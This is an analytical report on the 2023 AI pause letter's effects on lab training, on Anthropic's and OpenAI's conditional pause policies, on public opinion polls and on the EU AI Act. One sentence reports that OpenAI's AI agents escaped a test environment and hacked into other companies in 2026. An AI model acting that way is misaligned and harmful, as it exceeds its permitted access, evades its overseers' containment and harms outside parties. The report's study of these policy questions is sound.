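On 13 April 2023, about two weeks after the letter was published, Sam Altman of OpenAI told an audience at MIT by video that his company was not training GPT-5 "and won't for some time". He was criticizing the letter, though people still cite his statement as the nearest thing to compliance. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, Altman called the letter "sort of silly" because an earlier draft included the claim that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. He added that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out. Only weeks before, OpenAI had released a plug-in that let GPT-4 browse the web.

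Altman gave a technical reason at the same event, saying that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways", according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023) reports that he repeated in June that GPT-5 training had not begun, because there was a lot of work to do first.

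It is less clear what OpenAI was training in the meantime. The Information reported that its engineers had begun a model code-named Arrakis in late 2022 to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and had scrapped it by mid-2023 because it was less efficient than they had hoped. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), a Wall Street Journal report on the delays to GPT-5, gives a different account. In the version printed in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2025), OpenAI started Arrakis in mid-2023 to test a design for its next big model, Orion. TechSpot, also summarising the Journal, says that project was 18 months old in December 2024, which would mean it began around June 2023.

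The two accounts disagree about when Arrakis began and what it was for, but according to both, OpenAI was building a new model during the six months. Altman's statements may still have been accurate, since a trial run for a design is not the training of GPT-5 itself. But they committed OpenAI to little, because it could train any number of models without calling any of them GPT-5.

Altman's remark doesn't count as compliance, because he was describing plans that OpenAI already had, not a change it made because of the letter. He gave technical reasons for those plans and told the same audience that he didn't think the letter was "the optimal way to address" safety. He also set no end date, offered no means of checking and asked nothing of his rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI took almost two years to release a model clearly larger than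 GPT-4, but Seetharaman attributes the delay to training runs that cost about half a billion dollars each and brought too little improvement.

### Why no company stopped

Tegmark attributed the continued training to competition. He told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom against each other". He said he had not expected the letter to stop them because no company could pause alone.

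The labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that all of them pause rather than all of them race. But a lab that races gains ground if its rivals pause and avoids falling behind if they don't, so each one races. The letter allowed for this by asking for a joint pause, and for governments to step in if the labs didn't agree to one. Aguirre told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow the release of AI if they wanted to.

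Tegmark's account rests on two claims, that competition was fierce and that company leaders wanted a collective pause. The companies' own statements confirm the first. The second rests mostly on private conversations that only Tegmark reported, and an executive talking to a worried professor has reason to sound sympathetic. If fear of rivals had been the only obstacle, a leading lab could have publicly offered to stop as soon as the others did, but none is known to have done so in 2023. Altman objected to the letter itself. Some leaders probably felt trapped while others simply disagreed, and Tegmark's account explains only the first group.

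In an interview published on 21 September 2023, he also told The Guardian that he now wanted no models more powerful than the existing ones until they met agreed safety standards. Agreeing on the standards, he said, "will naturally cause the pause". Two days earlier, Anthropic had put into effect a policy based on a similar idea, but with standards it wrote itself.

### Conditional pause commitments

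A conditional pause commitment is a company's promise to stop training or release if a model reaches a stated level of danger before adequate safeguards are ready. Anthropic (2023) made the first one in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophe through misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

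Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure that counts better training methods as extra computation. Because a model might become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic aimed to make the tests trip at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. Suppose a test trips at 100 units and the danger begins at 600. In the worst case, a model passes at 99 units and is next tested at 396, where the test trips before the model becomes dangerous.

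If the ASL-3 safeguards are ready, Anthropic switches them on and training continues. If they are not, training stops while staff investigate. They may decide that the test was too cautious, write a better one and resume. If the model really is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the safeguards exist. If the model has already passed that level, Anthropic locks down its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and its leaders consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

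The letter would have immediately stopped all training beyond GPT-4. Anthropic's policy didn't stop any training in 2023, because Claude 2 was below the threshold and Anthropic thought its rivals' models probably were too. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and kept training. The policy was meant to work this way, since a company that always has its safeguards ready in time never has to pause. But outsiders can't easily distinguish such a company from one that sets its thresholds too high.

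OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which scored models from low to critical in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place, and would not develop one further if it still scored critical. The framework had its first prominent use in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies similarly promised governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's.

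There is little evidence that the 2023 letter led to these policies. Anthropic's policy credits Paul Christiano, ARC Evals (a group that tests models for dangerous abilities) and government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States, but not the letter. Before GPT-4's release, ARC had also tested whether the model could copy itself, so a central part of the method predates the letter. If the letter had led to the policies, it would deserve considerable credit, because, as Williams and Freund note, lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on them.

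The closest evidence of a link between calls for a pause and these policies is an October 2023 essay, *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). Karnofsky wrote that people kept asking him whether he favoured a pause while he was helping to get the policies adopted. He said he would want an immediate global pause if everyone shared his views. But few people did, and he presented the policies as a "robustly good compromise" that might win much wider support for pausing under certain conditions. He was married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in the company, so he was not neutral. Still, the essay shows that the public debate about pausing affected how one of the policies' main advocates presented them. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have written a different policy, or none, without the letter. Advocates of a pause could also use the essay to argue that the policies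 gave companies a respectable alternative to stopping. Karnofsky saw a risk that governments would treat the policies as sufficient.

### Anthropic's retreat in February 2026

A company that can end its own pause faces the same commercial pressure to end it as it faced not to start it. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about its own general promise to stop if safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its policy with a third version that dropped the promise. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strongest safeguards moved into the recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

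Anthropic's main reason was one Tegmark had given in 2023. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

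Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Politics had also moved against regulation. Some of the safeguards might be impossible for any single company to achieve. The think tank RAND, for example, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

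Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment the company would not follow in practice. But they also see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. They expect a published report that calls the risk unacceptable to have less effect if the company carries on.

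How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm its promise had been. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote widened the emergency exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky, who had led work on the new version, cites such clauses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as proof that Anthropic could always revise its commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless concluded Anthropic had broken them. Both readings have some basis, because the policy included the exception but its headline promise had given people little reason to look for it.

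Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay would last for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. A pause has the fewest drawbacks in those situations. The policy no longer requires one in a close race against careless rivals, the situation the letter's organisers feared most.

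On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

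## Media attention and public opinion after the 2023 letter

The companies kept training, but the letter's organisers claimed to have changed public opinion, and Max Tegmark cited polls as proof. That claim is hard to check because, as Our World in Data observes, comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare and most surveys cover only one point in time. One useful American series goes back to 2021. Another began about six days after the letter became public, too late to show earlier opinion.

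### Support for a six-month pause

On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter asking for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those polled, 69% supported a pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

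YouGov polled another 1,000 people from 7 to 11 April to check whether naming only the letter's supporters had biased the answers. It randomly gave each person one of three wordings of the question. That month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research nonprofit, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version.

| Poll (April 2023) | What people heard about the letter | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
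| YouGov, 3 April | Over 1,000 technology leaders signed; their fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Same as on 3 April | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Same, plus the critics' case | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders signed; others disagree | 51% | 25% |

The 7–11 April poll is the best evidence of how naming the letter affects support, because it randomly assigned respondents to different wordings. Naming the letter raised support by four points, and adding the critics' case lowered it by one. But only about 330 people saw each wording, so the true effect of naming the letter could be anywhere from zero to about ten points.

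Support for the original wording was eight points lower than a week earlier, a bigger difference than any rewording produced. The later poll covered only citizens, who were first presented with nine ways the human race might end, and this may have made AI seem less urgent compared with nuclear war. Interest in the letter may also have declined.

Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain its lower figure. But its poll also offered a neutral option, which 20% chose. Some of them would presumably have picked a side in the YouGov polls, which had no such option.

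On every wording, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one, but many supporters may not have felt strongly. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. Pausing "some kinds of AI development" is also a mild proposal. In a 2024 British survey (Center for Data Innovation, 2024), a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people called a bad idea than a good one.

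All these polls came after the letter, so none of them shows that it changed anyone's mind.

### News coverage and searches

Coverage of AI was growing fast well before the letter. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, online news sites began to cover ChatGPT heavily in January and February 2023. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023.

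An interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward, gives no clear answer here because the projection depends on how headlines are assumed to grow. Growth by the same number each month would have led to about 4,700 headlines in April, and growth by the same percentage to about 9,900. An actual count of 7,000 would be far above the first projection and far below the second. The release of GPT-4 could also explain a jump.

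The tone of the coverage changed too. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles published on 18 free English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software labelled the situations described in sentences about AI, and the share of labels for warnings tripled. In a hand-coded set of 400 sentences about danger, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it.

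The letter probably contributed to this, since reporters covering it would naturally write that experts had "warned" of something. But the post-launch period covers four months before the letter and two months after it, and Ryazanov and colleagues make no causal claim. They trace much of the darker tone to specific abuses such as fraud, which were not the letter's main subject. Vague threats from AI, which are closer to its theme, rose from about 15% to about 30% of the danger sentences. Comparing the same articles from before and after 28 March would be a better test of the letter's influence, although the effect of GPT-4 would still be hard to rule out.

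*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of ten European and American newspapers, covers the same twelve months. It reports that headlines about AI rose from 273 to 1,409 and became more negative. An index of "AI anxiety" rose by 61% in the regional papers but fell by 7% in the national ones, which are more likely to report on an open letter. This is weak evidence against the idea that the calls caused the alarm, but the index also includes features such as question marks and pronouns, so it is a poor measure of fear of extinction.

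On 8 June 2023, Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper database for English-language articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found more than 2,000 since 2005. Interest had been climbing since about 2017, and she describes the discussion as exploding in 2023. In her account, the extinction warning of 30 May caused more of a stir than the March letter. She ran her search only nine days after the warning, too soon to tell whether the attention would last.

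Google searches for AI surged after ChatGPT came out. Searches about existential risk from AI rose in the spring of 2023 but had fallen back by late that year. If the letter and the warning made the public more curious about extinction, the effect seems to have been short-lived.

### Concern about AI, 2021 to 2026

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by early August 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023). The later survey covered 11,201 adults and ran from 31 July to 6 August. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) extends the series to June 2026.

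YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", a question closer to the calls' message. It first asked this on 3 April 2023, in the same poll as the pause question, and repeated it that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported two more.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity |
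|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% (November) | – |
| 2022 | 38% (December) | – |
| 2023 | 52% (July–August) | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (November–December) |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | – |

Before 2023, Pew's figure had risen by one point in 13 months. At that rate, it would have reached about 39% by August 2023. The actual figure was about 13 points higher, and the increase lasted. But the increase happened sometime during a period of more than seven months that included ChatGPT's rapid spread, GPT-4's release, the letter, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, and the extinction warning. Two polls aren't enough to determine how much each of these contributed.

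Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 among those who had heard a little. If news of the calls had driven the rise, one would expect it to be steepest among people who followed AI closely. Some people will have moved from one group to the other, which blurs the comparison. Still, it seems that Americans didn't need to follow AI news closely to become worried.

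By late 2024, fear of extinction in YouGov's polls had fallen ten points from its April 2023 level, while general concern in Pew's polls had hardly changed. Fear of extinction then rose six points between March and June 2025, when none of the major calls came out. The June poll surveyed about 1,100 people, so that rise is only slightly larger than sampling error would explain.

The overall share of people more concerned than excited about AI has stayed steady in Pew Research Center's surveys since 2023, but it has changed within age groups. Among under-30s it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The rise among under-30s is more likely due to concern about jobs than about extinction. Pew found that 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in 2026, up from 61% in 2024.

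A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 17 May 2023 does not show that fear of AI had grown in the six weeks since YouGov's April poll, because the questions were different. Reuters/Ipsos found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). Another 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. In the YouGov poll, 46% said they were concerned about AI ending humanity. It is easier to agree that AI could be a threat than to say one is concerned that it will end the human race.

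In January 2023, before the letter, 55% of Americans told Monmouth University that they favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In April, after the letter, Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question and got 70%. This is weak evidence of rising alarm, because the share who expected AI to do more harm than good was lower in April, at 31% against 41%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and the two organisations recruited people differently, which could account for much of both gaps.

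In Britain, the share of people who named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in June 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) links the increase to both ChatGPT and the extinction warning, but the gap of more than a year between the polls makes the warning's effect hard to isolate. The share who wanted the government to plan for threats from AI rose 20 points in a year, to 64%. The warning may have led more people to see AI as a danger, but people were no more likely than before to expect human extinction in their lifetimes.

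### Experiments with extinction messages

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because researchers decide who sees a message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated possible effects of AI.

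The headlines about AI causing existential catastrophes raised people's belief that it could cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest for five alarming headlines in a row, and the researchers measured them in the same survey, before they could fade.

The experiments mainly tested a common complaint about the extinction warning, that talk of doomsday distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this. In their first study, existential headlines raised belief in AI's immediate harms by 0.18. In the second, people who read such headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. The third and largest study did not reproduce the drop. Its participants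 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence about individuals, but the complaint is often about institutions. Even if the public can worry about two things at once, parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, accepts the finding about individuals but treats the effects on funding, agendas and regulators' attention as open questions.

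Fear of extinction may also do little to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not led to sustained public action. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups, which have an interest in finding messages that work, but their result agrees with the Pew figures on jobs.

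### Polls since 2025

A majority of Americans already supported a pause before the Statement on Superintelligence came out on 22 October 2025. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults that ended on 4 August. It found that 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. Support for the six-month pause was similar in April 2023. The questions differ too much for a firm comparison, but the results give no sign that support grew much after two years of publicity.

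Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans would keep government rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. After the statement, a Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May 2026, 71% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*). Because these pollsters asked different questions, their results can't show whether the statement changed public opinion.

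Polls that repeated the same question over time had mixed results. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). That period includes the statement, but also eleven months of new products and news about jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government did too little to regulate AI in February and March 2026, and 68% in June and July, a difference that could be chance.

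### Polls by campaigners

Advocacy groups have paid for their own polls. These polls may be accurate, but a group that wants a particular result can choose the questions and decide whether to publish the answers.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published three days before the Statement on Superintelligence, reports that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI, more like the oversight of medicines than self-regulation by the industry. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed. The survey ended before the statement came out, so it cannot show the statement's effect. It was more useful to the institute as evidence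 about the "strong public buy-in" that the statement required before the prohibition could be lifted, because it suggested that such support did not yet exist.

In its full report, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who scored well on a test of knowledge about current AI wanted stricter rules, but frequent users and self-described experts had views closer to those of low scorers.

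In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence in the extinction warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which only about 40% did. People can also easily agree that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority" without wanting any particular policy.

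### How much of the change could belong to the calls

Concern in Pew's surveys rose about 13 points more than the earlier trend, and all the calls and warnings of 2023 together could have added at most that much. The experiments allow a rough guess at how much they did add. Assuming that answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, a rise of 0.25 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move roughly 8% of people across a cutoff in the middle of the scale. If a third of Americans saw coverage of the calls as concentrated as the headlines in the experiments, concern in the whole population would rise by a little under three points, or about a fifth of the jump.

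This guess may be too high, because it assumes that the effect lasted until August and that fear of catastrophe turned fully into unease about AI in daily life. It may also be too low, for two reasons. Real coverage went on for months and featured famous names. Most people's opinions must also have come from the news or other people rather than from experience, since only about one in six Americans had used a generative AI program by early May, according to Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023).

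The 2023 warnings about AI could plausibly account for between none and a third of the rise in public concern. A share of half or more would be hard to reconcile with the steep rise among people who had heard only a little about AI, or with fear of extinction fading while general concern stayed high. The letter's own share must be smaller, since the extinction warning and Hinton's resignation came in the same months.

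Later calls coincided with even less change in public opinion. Pew's figure rose from 50% in 2025 to 52% in June 2026, within the margin of error, although the Statement on Superintelligence gathered tens of thousands of signatures between the two polls. Pew conducted the second poll a month before employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, so it cannot reflect that statement or the calls that followed in the autumn.

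## The European Parliament and the AI Act

The Future of Life Institute's list of developments since its letter begins with the EU strengthening its draft AI law. The EU did strengthen it, but judging whether the letter contributed requires knowing what the drafts contained before the letter became public on 28 March 2023. In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, the Parliament and the Council (which represents the national governments) each write their own version, and the three then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. This process leaves a good record because many of the drafts are public and others leak.

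### The Act before the letter

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for a list of "high-risk" uses, such as managing critical infrastructure. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) noted on 15 March that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI and mentioned chatbots only to give them minimal transparency duties.

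Governments started to fill this gap before ChatGPT was released. In May 2022 they discussed a French draft that defined general-purpose AI systems and set requirements for them, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council adopted its version of the Act on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that this version included a new title on AI systems with many possible purposes. But Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains that the high-risk rules would not apply to these systems directly, and that secondary legislation would specify how to apply them after a detailed impact assessment.

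Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, led the Parliament's work as co-rapporteurs. They presented their own proposals for general-purpose AI on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 and two weeks before the letter became public. Developers would have to submit to external audits of their systems' performance, predictability, safety and interpretability, Meyer reported, citing the news site Euractiv. They would also have to document any risks they couldn't mitigate and look for biases in their training data.

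The claim that the letter brought general-purpose AI into the Act, or gave the Parliament the idea of auditing it, therefore fails a hoop test. The Institute's lobbying for such coverage, which began in 2021, is a separate matter. The letter could only have made the rules stricter or harder for opponents to remove.

### The MEPs' letter of 17 April 2023

The "formal reply from the European Parliament" that Hurst mentioned was a letter from 12 of its members (MEPs), not from the institution. *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (Tudorache, Benifei and colleagues, 2023) was signed by the two co-rapporteurs, eight "shadow" rapporteurs who followed the bill for their political groups, and two members who had led other committees' opinions on it. They ranged from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. They were negotiating the Parliament's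 text, so they were in a position to keep any promise they made about it.

The MEPs wrote that they "took note" of the 2023 letter and shared some of its concerns, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They said they agreed with what they took to be its core message, the "need for significant political attention". This was a generous reading of a letter whose main demand was a pause. The MEPs mentioned that demand but neither endorsed it nor argued against it. They asked AI companies to be more transparent, make their models safer and keep control of them, but did not ask them to stop training.

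The MEPs' main promise was to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are general models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The MEPs explained that the Act was built to regulate specific high-risk uses and needed a complementary set of rules for powerful general-purpose systems.

They explained their change of approach by saying that the arrival of powerful AI, public access to it and its rapid improvement had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", and mentioned the 2023 letter only afterwards. By their account, the technology changed their minds and the letter gave them an occasion to say so. This account isn't conclusive, because politicians may prefer to say they are responding to events rather than to campaigners, but the co-rapporteurs' March proposals support it.

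The MEPs also asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They wanted the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU and US officials, to agree on a preliminary agenda. Inquirer's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI* (2023) shows that the request made international news the next day. The summit was the MEPs' own idea, since the 2023 letter had not asked for one. Britain, rather than the EU or the US, hosted the first AI safety summit that November.

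Besides the Institute, a group of prominent AI researchers was also pressing the EU that month. *AI experts urge E.U. to tighten the reins on tools like ChatGPT* (2023), also published on 17 April, reports that the group had issued a brief urging the EU to cover general-purpose AI, which they argued could "set the regulatory tone" for the world. Unlike the 2023 letter, the brief was specifically about the AI Act, so it is at least as plausible a source for changes to the Act's text that spring.

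### The votes of May and June 2023

Parliament's two lead committees approved their version of the Act on 11 May, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* counts the new duties for foundation models among the most noteworthy differences from the Commission's and Council's texts. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models and document them. They would have to comply before putting a model on the market, according to Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*.

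The definition of a foundation model nearly matched the one the co-rapporteurs had given for general-purpose AI on 14 March. Both covered AI "trained on broad data at scale" and "designed for generality of output". The later one changed "system" to "model" and "tasks" to "distinctive tasks", and the Parliament added a separate definition of general-purpose AI systems. The similarity is strong evidence that the MEPs kept their April promise partly by reworking text they already had.

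One rule became weaker after the 2023 letter. In March the co-rapporteurs had proposed external audits, which the letter also demanded, but the text adopted in June mentioned independent experts only as one way of evaluating a model. If the letter had strongly influenced the drafting, this rule would have been one of the least likely to soften.

The Parliament also added a requirement to disclose the copyrighted material used to train generative AI. Reuters reported in late April that negotiators had drawn it up within the previous two weeks (*EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*, carried by Lincoln Daily News). The timing, shortly after the 2023 letter and at about the time of the MEPs' reply, is weak evidence that the letter led to the requirement, because the letter had not mentioned copyright. According to Reuters' source, some committee members had wanted to ban training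 on copyrighted material altogether, and disclosure was the compromise.

### Von der Leyen quotes the extinction warning

Von der Leyen (2023) quoted the May extinction warning in full to the Parliament on 13 September 2023, in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported that she attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then proposed a global panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, in which scientists, technology companies and independent experts would assess AI.

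The quotation shows that the head of the Commission knew of the warning and considered it respectable enough to repeat in her most important speech of the year. It isn't evidence that the March letter influenced her. Her speech also could not have affected the Parliament's position on foundation models, which members had adopted three months earlier. The speech might have encouraged Commission officials to defend strict rules in the trilogues that autumn, but we would need internal instructions or testimony from the negotiators to establish that.

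### The November dispute and the December deal

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and led the negotiations for the governments. In early November it circulated draft duties for foundation models, with a "high-impact" category for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper that month they proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and that the law regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young companies developing such models, had lobbied against the rules.

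The Spanish presidency then offered a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the governments dated 28 November, describes provisions with "only very limited obligations", which companies could meet by following codes of practice. Models in the stricter category, now called models with "systemic risk", would have extra duties. Several of these provisions had changed in the draft that negotiators had by 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023).

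| Provision | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation that puts a model in the stricter category | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Business users in the EU that put it there | At least 10,000 | No such rule |
| Evaluation of models | All general-purpose models | Only the stricter category, with adversarial testing added |
| Risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess | From release and use | From development too |

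Over eight days, the AI Act's draft rules became stricter for the most powerful models and in some ways lighter for the rest. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement late on 8 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The December draft also contains the passage closest to the calls' concerns. A recital, the part of an EU law that explains its reasons, lists AI risks that include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The 2023 letter had also warned of losing control, but the drafters credited "international approaches", and the phrase about control appears word for word in the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park five weeks earlier. The G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers, published on 30 October, describes self-replicating models in nearly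 the same words as the recital. If the calls influenced this part of the Act, they probably did so through the Bletchley summit or the G7.

### The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold and the final duties

The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. For example, at six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on another 9 trillion tokens adds 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which brings the total to just over 10<sup>25</sup> and puts the model in the stricter category.

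The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. If a model trained with less compute is comparably capable, the Commission can add it to the category too. It can also change the threshold as training methods improve.

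Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is well below the threshold in the November draft but above the one in the December draft, which was ten times lower.

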